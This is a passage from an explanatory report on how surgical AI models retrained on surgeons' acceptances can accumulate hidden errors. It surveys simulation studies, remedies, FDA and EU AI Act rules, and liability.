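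They imagined doctors who give a patient only palliative care because a model has wrongly predicted death. The patient then dies, and the record seems to confirm the prediction. To simulate this, the researchers changed survivors' labels to death when the model had predicted death, with a probability that represented the doctors' trust in the model. This probability plays the same role as the false acceptance rate, a. They left the labels unchanged when the model had wrongly predicted survival, since those patients would receive treatment and die anyway.

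In the main simulations, the models began with a false positive rate of 20%, predicting death for 20% of the survivors. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, that is 180 of the 900 survivors. If doctors trust every prediction, the new data contains 280 death labels, 180 of them false. With full trust, the false positive rate kept growing as the researchers updated the model.

Resetting the model's threshold didn't prevent this. After each update, the researchers chose the risk score above which the model predicts death so that the false positive rate on the recorded data was 20% again. In the example, however, the 180 patients with false labels no longer count as survivors, so the new threshold flags 20% of the remaining 720, which is another 144. If the model still ranks patients in the same order, its actual false positive rate is now 324 out of 900, or 36%. Another round would raise it to 49%.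 Clean data from before the model's release slows this increase by diluting the false labels.

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, can hide the problem because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. In one simulation, the AUC stayed stable while the false positive rate rose.

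Another simulation followed the patients year by year, and in this one the AUC did get worse. A model never updated after 1997 did worse than one updated every year on clean labels, but better than one updated on contaminated labels.

The decline was slower when the simulated doctors trusted the model less. Adam and colleagues also tried letting trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose, which seems more realistic. This helped one type of model but not another. They measured the false positive rate on the original training data, where the second model's rate was falling because its threshold had gone up. The simulated doctors therefore trusted it more while it was getting worse on new patients. Real surgeons could make a similar mistake if a company kept quoting accuracy figures from before the first release.

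### How much old data to keep

The decline also depended on how the model was updated. A single small adjustment using only the latest batch of data worked worst, and retraining on only the past year of data was also among the worst methods. Fully retraining the model on all the data, starting from its previous version, was among the best. Earlier research had recommended retraining on the past year for the same hospital, because that method adapted fastest when the hospital changed its records system. A method that handles distribution shift well can therefore be a poor choice when the labels are contaminated.

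Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, extended the work to two non-medical datasets, one on income and one on credit risk. How often they updated the model made no significant difference if they kept all the old data, but frequent updates did more damage if they kept only a sliding window of recent data. Once the window has moved past the original training data, the model has influenced every batch in it.

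Larger models were more vulnerable. With an initial false positive rate of 20%, the performance of a neural network with four hidden layers fell much faster than that of logistic regression. The network had done better on clean labels once it had enough data, but it could also fit false labels more closely. Standard methods for preventing overfitting helped considerably. Models that predict surgical steps from video are usually far larger than these models, so they may also be at risk, though nobody can work out the size of the effect from hospital records.

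One comparison is directly relevant to the patented robot, which prompts the surgeon to confirm a step only when its score is low. The researchers compared a model with a 20% false positive rate, where half of the errors became labels, with a model with a 10% rate, where all of them did. Both produced about the same number of false labels at first, but the first model's performance declined less. Its corrections removed errors of every kind, whereas the second model's stricter threshold removed only borderline ones. Checking a random sample of predictions may therefore protect the training data better than checking only the uncertain ones.

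### Removing suspect labels

Both papers tested ways to clean the data before retraining. The crudest method, discarding every new patient for whom the model had predicted death, was the most effective. In the 2020 simulations, it came closest to the ideal of removing exactly the false labels. Randomly discarding the excess deaths worked nearly as well, but discarding the deaths the model was least sure about worked worse than discarding at random.

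Discarding predicted deaths works in this setting because only those predictions can create false labels, and the model's many predictions of survival remain usable. In surgery, a surgeon can wrongly accept any predicted step, so the equivalent method would discard every acceptance and train only on alterations and shadow-mode data. If surgeons accept 96% of predictions, very little data would remain, and the alterations would come mostly from situations that were difficult for the model. The method may also have looked better than it was, because it improved the AUC on this dataset even without any contamination.

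The researchers also tried more sophisticated methods of identifying individual false labels, such as leaving out a case and checking whether the model improved. On the credit data, none of these methods beat random guessing, probably because the false labels agree with what the model already predicts and so don't stand out as mistakes.

A simpler correction adjusts the training formula for a known rate of false labels. It slowed the decline with almost no extra computation, although it worked less well on the income data. For surgery, developers would need to know how many wrong steps surgeons accept, which the log doesn't record.

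### Errors that a model inherits

A simple formula shows how far label contamination could go. Let e be a version's error rate, and let b be the rate of fresh errors that each new version makes. (Earlier, b stood for the share of correct steps that surgeons stop.) Suppose that developers train each version on the responses to the one before. It learns the right step from every correction but repeats every error that surgeons accepted. Then

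e(next) = b + a·e.

The error rate stops changing when it reaches b / (1 − a). If b is 4%, it settles at 8% when surgeons accept half of the errors, and at 20% when they accept 80%. Starting from a first version with only fresh errors, the rates are:

| Version | Errors if a = 50% | Rejected | Errors if a = 80% | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
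| 5 | 7.8% | 3.9% | 13.4% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Eventually | 8.0% | 4.0% | 20.0% | 4.0% |

In both cases, surgeons end up rejecting 4% of predictions, because the rejection rate, e(1 − a), always equals b once the error rate has settled. The rejection rate therefore measures how many fresh errors the model makes, but not how many it has inherited. Out of 1,000 predictions, surgeons accept 40 wrong ones in the first case and 160 in the second.

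In the early versions, the less attentive surgeons also reject fewer predictions, so their hospital's model would seem better. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes an extreme form of this, in which people follow predictions closely and the differences between the predictions and the recorded answers can shrink towards zero. A developer who relied on the log would conclude that the model was almost perfect.

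### When the assumptions fail

Older data can lower the error rate a lot, but the formula ignores it. If clean labels from before the first release always carried half the weight in training, the model would inherit only half as many errors. With a at 80%, the error rate would settle at 6.7% instead of 20%. But the log keeps growing, so developers would have to keep increasing the weight of each clean label to maintain that share.

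The fresh error rate may also fall as the model sees more operations. Halving b to 2% would halve both final error rates, so retraining could improve a model despite some contamination.

However, surgeons notice some errors much more easily than others. Suppose half of the fresh errors are obvious, and surgeons accept 20% of them, while the other half are subtle, and surgeons accept 90%. The obvious errors settle at 2.5% and the subtle ones at 20%, for a total of 22.5%. Using the average acceptance rate of 55% would give only 8.9%. After several rounds, most of the remaining errors are subtle ones.

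Surgeons might become more careful as errors become more frequent. If a falls as the error rate rises, so that a = 1 − e, the formula becomes e(next) = b + (1 − e)e, which settles when e² = b. With b at 4%, the error rate is again 20%. This is better than full trust, under which errors would keep accumulating, but it is still five times b.

The formula also assumes that if surgeons accept 80% of the occurrences of an error, the next version will make it 80% as often. A model that always displays its most probable step may not behave that way. If 80% of the labels for a recurring situation are wrong in the same way, the wrong step is the most probable one, and the model will display it every time. If only 40% are wrong and the rest agree on the right step, the error will disappear. Errors therefore accumulate with each version once the acceptance rate exceeds about 50%.

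Finally, surgeons sometimes reject correct steps. This raises the rejection rate and, if they substitute a worse step, adds errors to the training data.

### When feedback stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that train on a growing mixture of human labels and labels the models produced. In their example, photographs of female healthcare workers could show either nurses or doctors. If two thirds of the labels are "nurse" and nothing in the images distinguishes the two, a model is most accurate if it always answers "nurse". Adding those answers to the training data makes the imbalance worse. A model that answered "nurse" two thirds of the time would make more mistakes but would leave the balance unchanged.

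Something similar could happen when two steps are both defensible. Suppose surgeons clip in two thirds of such situations and dissect further in the rest. If the model always displays "clip", surgeons who would have dissected may accept it because they don't object to clipping. Dissection would then gradually disappear from the data, even though nobody made an error.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on this kind of drift. In each round, let people add m labels and the model add k. Let δ be the most by which the bias of a newly trained model can differ from the bias of its training data. The model's bias then never departs from that of the original human labels by more than

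δ(m + k)/m.

To derive this, let B be the model's eventual bias relative to human labels. After many rounds, the model has supplied a share k/(m + k) of the data, so the data has a bias of B × k/(m + k). Training can add at most δ, which gives B = δ + B × k/(m + k), and solving for B gives the limit. This is the formula for inherited errors, with the model's share of the labels in place of a.

If δ is 2 percentage points, the drift can't exceed 4 points when people supply half of the labels, or 20 points when they supply a tenth. The share of labels that people supply therefore matters as much as the training method. A step the surgeon accepts should count as a human label only if the surgeon would have chosen it anyway.

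The guarantee is useful only when δ is small. In the nurse example, δ is at least 33 points, because two thirds of the labels but all of the model's answers are "nurse". The proof also assumes that predictions don't change which situations arise. That is reasonable for tagging photographs, but not for a robot whose last step determines what its camera sees next.

In experiments, the feedback was stable for a simple image classification task. It amplified gender bias when models labelled the roles of people in images, and it made generated text more toxic and repetitive. Models that sampled text at random were more stable than models that searched for the most probable text.

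A surgical system could sample its predictions too, but surgeons would then see different advice in identical situations. Adam and colleagues warned in 2020 that such inconsistency could make clinicians distrust a model. Displaying both steps with their probabilities seems more sensible, and it would also show the surgeon that there is a choice.

With no human labels, m is zero and the limit is infinite. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested this extreme by training language models on radiology reports for five generations, each using only the previous generation's reports. The reports came to describe a narrower range of pathology and became less reliable for diagnosis. This is a useful warning about unchecked synthetic data, but surgeons who correct even a small share of predictions supply information that those models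 never received.

### More accurate, but harder to judge

Surgeons who work with a model for months learn where it tends to fail. An update can make that knowledge wrong, even if the new version is more accurate overall.

Suppose the first version is right in all 80 routine situations but in only 10 of 20 difficult ones. The surgeon has learned this, so she checks only the difficult predictions and catches all 10 errors. The update is right in 76 of the routine situations and 19 of the difficult ones. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%, but if she continues to check only the difficult predictions, she accepts four wrong steps instead of none. Those four go into the training data for the next version.

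Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, describe a measure that Bansal and colleagues proposed for this problem. It is the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right. In their example with 11 patients, the old version is right for 9 and the new version for 10, but the new version is right for only 8 of the original 9, so its compatibility is 8/9.

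The surgeon's update would score at least 94%, because it keeps 76 of the 80 routine successes and at least 9 of the 10 difficult ones. A high average score can hide new errors in the situations where nobody is checking, so developers should also report compatibility separately for the kinds of steps that surgeons usually accept without much thought.

Ötles and colleagues propose a form of the measure for models that rank patients by risk. It uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other didn't. Of the pairs the old model ranked correctly, it gives the share that the updated model also ranks correctly. They added this measure to the training objective for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Compatibility rose by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035), without a significant loss of AUC. The gain is small, and it was measured on patient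 records, so it is only indirect evidence of how clinicians would respond to the update.

Measuring compatibility also requires correct labels. If surgeons accepted an error and the log records it as a success, the new version scores higher for repeating it. Telling surgeons what has changed, with examples of the new errors, would avoid this problem and probably require fewer resources than retraining the model for compatibility.

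### What the remedies would cost in surgery

Hiding the prediction in a random sample of steps, as in shadow mode, gives developers labels the model hasn't influenced and lets them estimate both unknowns in the formula. If the model's prediction differs from the surgeon's choice in 20% of hidden steps, but surgeons reject 4% of displayed predictions, then e is about 20% and a is about 1 − 4/20, or 80%. The estimate of a will be too high if surgeons would sometimes have been equally happy with the step the model predicted.

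A hospital with 500 operations a year and 17 steps in each could get 425 clean labels a year by hiding 5% of the model's predictions. Those would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 20%, but too few to fix the training data. If hidden steps counted the same as the others, the final error rate in the 80% case would fall only from 20% to 16.7%. Surgeons would also lose the model's help in the hidden steps, which is hard to justify if that help prevents injuries. With a robot, they would have to perform those steps themselves.

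Recording the surgeon's choice first avoids that loss, because the surgeon still sees the prediction afterwards. Adam and colleagues proposed in 2022 to record clinicians' opinions just before and just after a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. The difference shows how much the prediction changed their minds. Asking takes very little time, but it would still be a significant interruption while the surgeon is controlling a bleed, so the software could ask only at calm moments. The sample would then miss the most stressful steps, when surgeons might rely on the model most.

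Independent review takes the least effort of the ways to find out whether errors are accumulating, because it can wait until after the operation. Among 100 randomly chosen acceptances, reviewers should find about 4 errors if a is 50% and about 17 if it is 80%. Two surgeons who each spent two minutes on every clip would need less than seven hours in total. Reviewing everything would take far too long, so an audit can measure the contamination but not remove much of it. The reviewers shouldn't see the model's prediction, because it could influence them too.

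*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends recording the source of every label and including AI-labelled cases in random audits. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes pausing retraining when AI has influenced too much of the data. According to that paper, no hospital system is known to do this, the threshold would be hard to set, and clinicians might see the tagging of AI-influenced data as surveillance.

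Another option is to give more weight to responses from better clinicians. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes this for training on clinicians' overrides, but acknowledges that it amplifies any bad habit those clinicians share. Until the system has learned whose judgement is good, it also gives careless acceptances as much weight as careful ones.

A model can also influence its training data when it learns from patient outcomes instead of surgeons' responses, because a useful prediction can change the outcome. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents deterioration, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm in the record.

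The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to choose values for a retraining simulation. In the scenario closest to CHARTwatch, an alert saved 10% of the patients who would otherwise have deteriorated. If the model detects 70 of every 100 such patients, its alerts save 7, and the data don't show that those 7 would have deteriorated. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up. Removing patients who had an alert and stayed well reduced the problem in some simulations, but the researchers say only that it may help.

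The surgical equivalent is a case where the model predicts "place another clip", the surgeon places it, and no leak follows. The good outcome doesn't show whether the extra clip was necessary. Complications are also rare and may take weeks to appear. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients after its release while remaining accurate, and that a model can be helping patients when it becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk ones. Outcomes are still worth collecting, but more as a check on safety than as labels for individual steps.

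Retraining on the full history takes none of the surgeons' time. It also reduces the risk that a model forgets rare conditions when it learns from new cases. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) calls this forgetting a potential source of critical blind spots. However, hospitals have to store years of video securely, and the model adapts more slowly when surgeons adopt a better technique. Old acceptances also remain in the history, so retraining on it protects the model only if much of it predates the first release or comes from hidden predictions.

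Whichever of these remedies developers choose, they need a test set that surgeons label without seeing any predictions and that is never used for training. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found that the quality of AI-assisted labels in a medical test can change the conclusions about which models are good. It also notes that physicians make mistakes and disagree, so a surgical test set would need several surgeons per case. The set would gradually go out of date as instruments and techniques change, but developers could refresh it with new steps that surgeons labelled with the prediction hidden.

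Developers could use the same test set to compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on acceptances and the other on independent labels. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes a similar comparison for models trained on labels from an AI judge, and reports finding no prospective study that had made it. For surgery, the comparison would mean paying experts to label at least one large batch of operations by hand.

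## American and European rules on devices that are retrained

A company that retrains a surgical prediction model may need permission to release the new version, even if it did better in testing. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. Later changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally require a new submission, so a model retrained every month could need 12 submissions a year.

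Congress created an alternative in December 2022, which lets a company include a predetermined change control plan in its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again. The current guidance for AI devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The 2024 edition has the same three parts, with detailed questions and examples.

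The guidance isn't binding, but companies must follow a plan once the FDA authorises it. If a company deviates from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

### The three parts of a plan

In the description, the company lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It also states whether people or software will make each update, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often updates will happen, which can range from once a year or less to continuous learning. Monthly retraining in which a person approves each version would count as manual. The FDA will also consider automatic updates, but suggests that companies set limits on them.

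The protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. In it, the company explains how it will collect cases, who will decide the right answers, and how it will keep the test cases away from the people developing the model. The test cases should generally come from several hospitals that supplied no training data. The company sets the pass mark in advance. If a new version fails because of the update itself, the company records the failure and doesn't release that version.

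The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy and each version may be up to 1 percentage point worse than the one before. After 12 monthly updates, accuracy could have fallen to 78%, even though every version passed. If no version may be more than 1 point worse than the original, accuracy can't fall below 89%.

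In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together. The risks would include new errors in routine steps that surgeons have stopped checking.

### What a monthly update could change

The FDA's hypothetical examples don't include a model that predicts surgical steps, but several are similar enough to suggest how the rules would apply:

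| Change to the surgical model | Likely treatment | Similar FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new gallbladder operations to improve accuracy | Advance approval | Retraining a patient monitor to reduce false alarms |
| Adapt the model to one hospital | Advance approval, if the plan explains when and why | Ventilator software adjusted to individual sites |
| Use video from a new camera | Advance approval, if the camera meets the plan's specifications | Skin lesion software on additional smartphones |
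| Predict the next step, when the original only recognised the current one | New submission | A patient monitor that begins to predict instability before it starts |
| Cover hysterectomy as well | New submission | Feeding-tube software that begins to detect collapsed lungs |
| Test against surgeons' acceptances instead of the expert panel named in the plan | New submission | Ventilator software tested against a different standard from the one in its plan |

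Letting the model control a robot would almost certainly need a new submission too, because a plan can't be used to change a device's intended use. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out that most changes to the plan also require a new submission, so the company can't easily get around these limits by rewriting it.

The last row of the table matters most for a model that learns from surgeons' responses. The FDA calls the source of correct answers the reference standard. When that standard is imperfect, the FDA asks whether the standard's errors are independent of the model's errors or positively correlated with them.

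Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 100 are wrong. If an expert panel mislabels 5% of steps at random, the model's measured accuracy will be about 86%, below the true 90%. If the company uses surgeons' responses instead, and surgeons accept 50 of the wrong predictions, measured accuracy will be 95%. If surgeons become less careful and accept 80, it will rise to 98% without any change in the model. Acceptances are therefore a poor reference standard, because each mistaken acceptance counts one of the model's errors as a correct prediction.

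A company could still train on acceptances and test on independent labels. The test would then reveal a decline in accuracy if the decline were large enough to detect.

### The AI Act and medical device law

In the European Union, a surgical prediction model will have to comply with both the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation. The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it uses AI and needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs this assessment.

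MedTech Europe, a trade association for manufacturers, writes in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it wanted the AI requirements to apply only through device law. In May 2026, negotiators exempted industrial AI applications but not medical devices.

The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, gave manufacturers more time. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, now have until 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among these products. The 2028 date therefore applies to surgical prediction models. The 2027 date may still apply to a few medical systems, such as software for emergency triage,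 which is on the stand-alone list.

Label contamination closely matches the feedback loops described in Article 15(4) of the Act. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

The article sets no limit on contamination and doesn't specify how to prevent it. Developers could reasonably hide some predictions from surgeons, or have independent reviewers check a sample of the predictions that surgeons accept. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if its developers retrain it offline every month and each version stays fixed while in use. The risk is the same as for a model that learns during use, so a cautious developer would assume that the article applies.

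Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override the output and stay aware of automation bias. The chest X-ray research suggested that awareness alone may not achieve much. Asking surgeons to name the next step before they see the system's prediction would probably help more than a warning in the manual.

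The AI Act also has an equivalent to the American plan. Under Article 43(4), changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't trigger a new assessment under the Act. But device law has its own rules on changes, and the notified body may still have to approve an update that could affect safety or performance. The same notified body can check both sets of requirements, which should avoid some duplication.

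The Omnibus clarifies the grace period for devices already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These devices generally don't have to meet the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly, which could discourage companies from making major improvements to older models.

### Do companies have to measure false acceptance?

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act explicitly requires companies to measure the false acceptance rate. The FDA's examples use measures such as sensitivity and specificity, which describe the model's performance rather than the surgeon's. The AI Act requires manufacturers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but Article 14 doesn't specify how to test whether human oversight works.

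An accuracy test can favour the model that leads surgeons to accept more wrong steps. Suppose version A is right 90% of the time and surgeons accept 30% of its errors. Version B is right 94% of the time, but its predictions look so convincing that surgeons accept 60% of its errors. Out of 1,000 predictions from each, surgeons would accept 30 wrong steps from version A and 36 from version B.

The FDA asks whether testing on stored cases is enough or whether users need to interact with the device, so its reviewers have a reason to request a simulator study with deliberately wrong predictions. The agency's list of planned guidance includes final documents on managing AI devices over their lifetime and on human factors (how people use a device), so more specific advice may follow.

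The FDA has also begun to consider evidence of this kind for generative AI, the type of AI behind GPT-4o. Its August 2026 discussion paper, which isn't official policy, acknowledges that some users may rely on incorrect outputs because they can't identify them, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment and review by clinicians among the possible forms of evidence. But shadow deployment can't measure false acceptance, because users don't see the predictions.

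The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would be a bad trade for a surgical model if the monitoring consisted mainly of counting overrides, because overrides become rarer both when the model improves and when surgeons stop checking it.

### Who is responsible when a surgeon accepts a wrong step?

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) is a white paper for SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons. Hashimoto and colleagues note that there is little legal precedent, but argue that the surgeon, the developer and the hospital could each be liable.

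Suppose a model predicts "clip the cystic duct" when the clip applier is around the main bile duct, and the surgeon accepts the prediction. The surgeon could be negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised the mistake. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software, so following the model's recommendation is unlikely to be much of a defence.

The developer could be liable if it tested the model poorly, or if it knew that the model often confused the ducts in inflamed tissue and didn't warn surgeons. The hospital could be liable if it failed to vet the system, monitor it or install a necessary update. More than one of them may have contributed to the same injury. Hashimoto and colleagues add that the developer's contract with the hospital may shift some of the risk between them.

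Retraining complicates all of this, because the developer may have replaced the model several times before the patient makes a claim. The white paper doesn't list the records that a court would need, but its account of liability suggests the following:

| Party | Question | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Would a prudent surgeon have noticed the error? | Video, the prediction as displayed, the surgeon's response and its timing, training on the system |
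| Developer | Did it test this version and warn of its limits? | Version number, test results, source of each training label, notes sent to users |
| Hospital | Did it check and maintain the system? | Approval decisions, audits, incident reports, installation dates |

The record of the surgeon's response should distinguish explicit acceptance from silence. The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, or longer if other laws require it. Six months may be too short, since a patient can make a claim years after an operation.

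Fear of liability could also distort the feedback. A surgeon might worry that rejecting a prediction will look bad if the patient later has a complication, and so accept a step they would otherwise have changed. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the public which suggests that this worry has some basis. In the survey, clinicians who rejected AI advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame when the outcome was bad. Nobody seems to have tested whether this worry changes how surgeons respond to predictions.

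### Locked models or frequent updates?

When the FDA issued its 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the US market were "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't change over time.

Locking a device has advantages. The hospital uses exactly the version that the developer tested, and surgeons have time to learn where it fails. If they accept a wrong prediction by mistake, that can't make the device worse, because it no longer learns from them.

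Monthly improvements may also be too small to verify. With 500 independent test steps and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. A gain of half a point would be hard to distinguish from chance, although testing both versions on the same steps would help. Reusing the same test set every month is also a problem, because developers gradually learn which changes pass. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this, and the obvious solution is to keep labelling new test cases, which is expensive.

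However, a locked model keeps all its errors, and it may become less accurate as instruments and techniques change. Suppose an update would prevent one bile duct injury in every 2,000 operations, and surgeons use the model in 20,000 operations a year. Delaying the update by six months would then result in five avoidable injuries.

The quality of the labels probably matters more than the update schedule. In the intensive care simulations, models that were never updated did better than models updated on contaminated labels. Frequent updates are therefore hard to justify until the developer can show that its labels are mostly right.

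A reasonable compromise would be for the company to retrain every month, run the new version in shadow mode, and release an update once or twice a year. Fixes for dangerous errors would need to be released faster, and the company could include both schedules in its change control plan. It should also be able to restore the previous version if an update goes wrong, as the FDA's questions to companies suggest. If it did so, it would need to warn surgeons that the old version's errors had returned.
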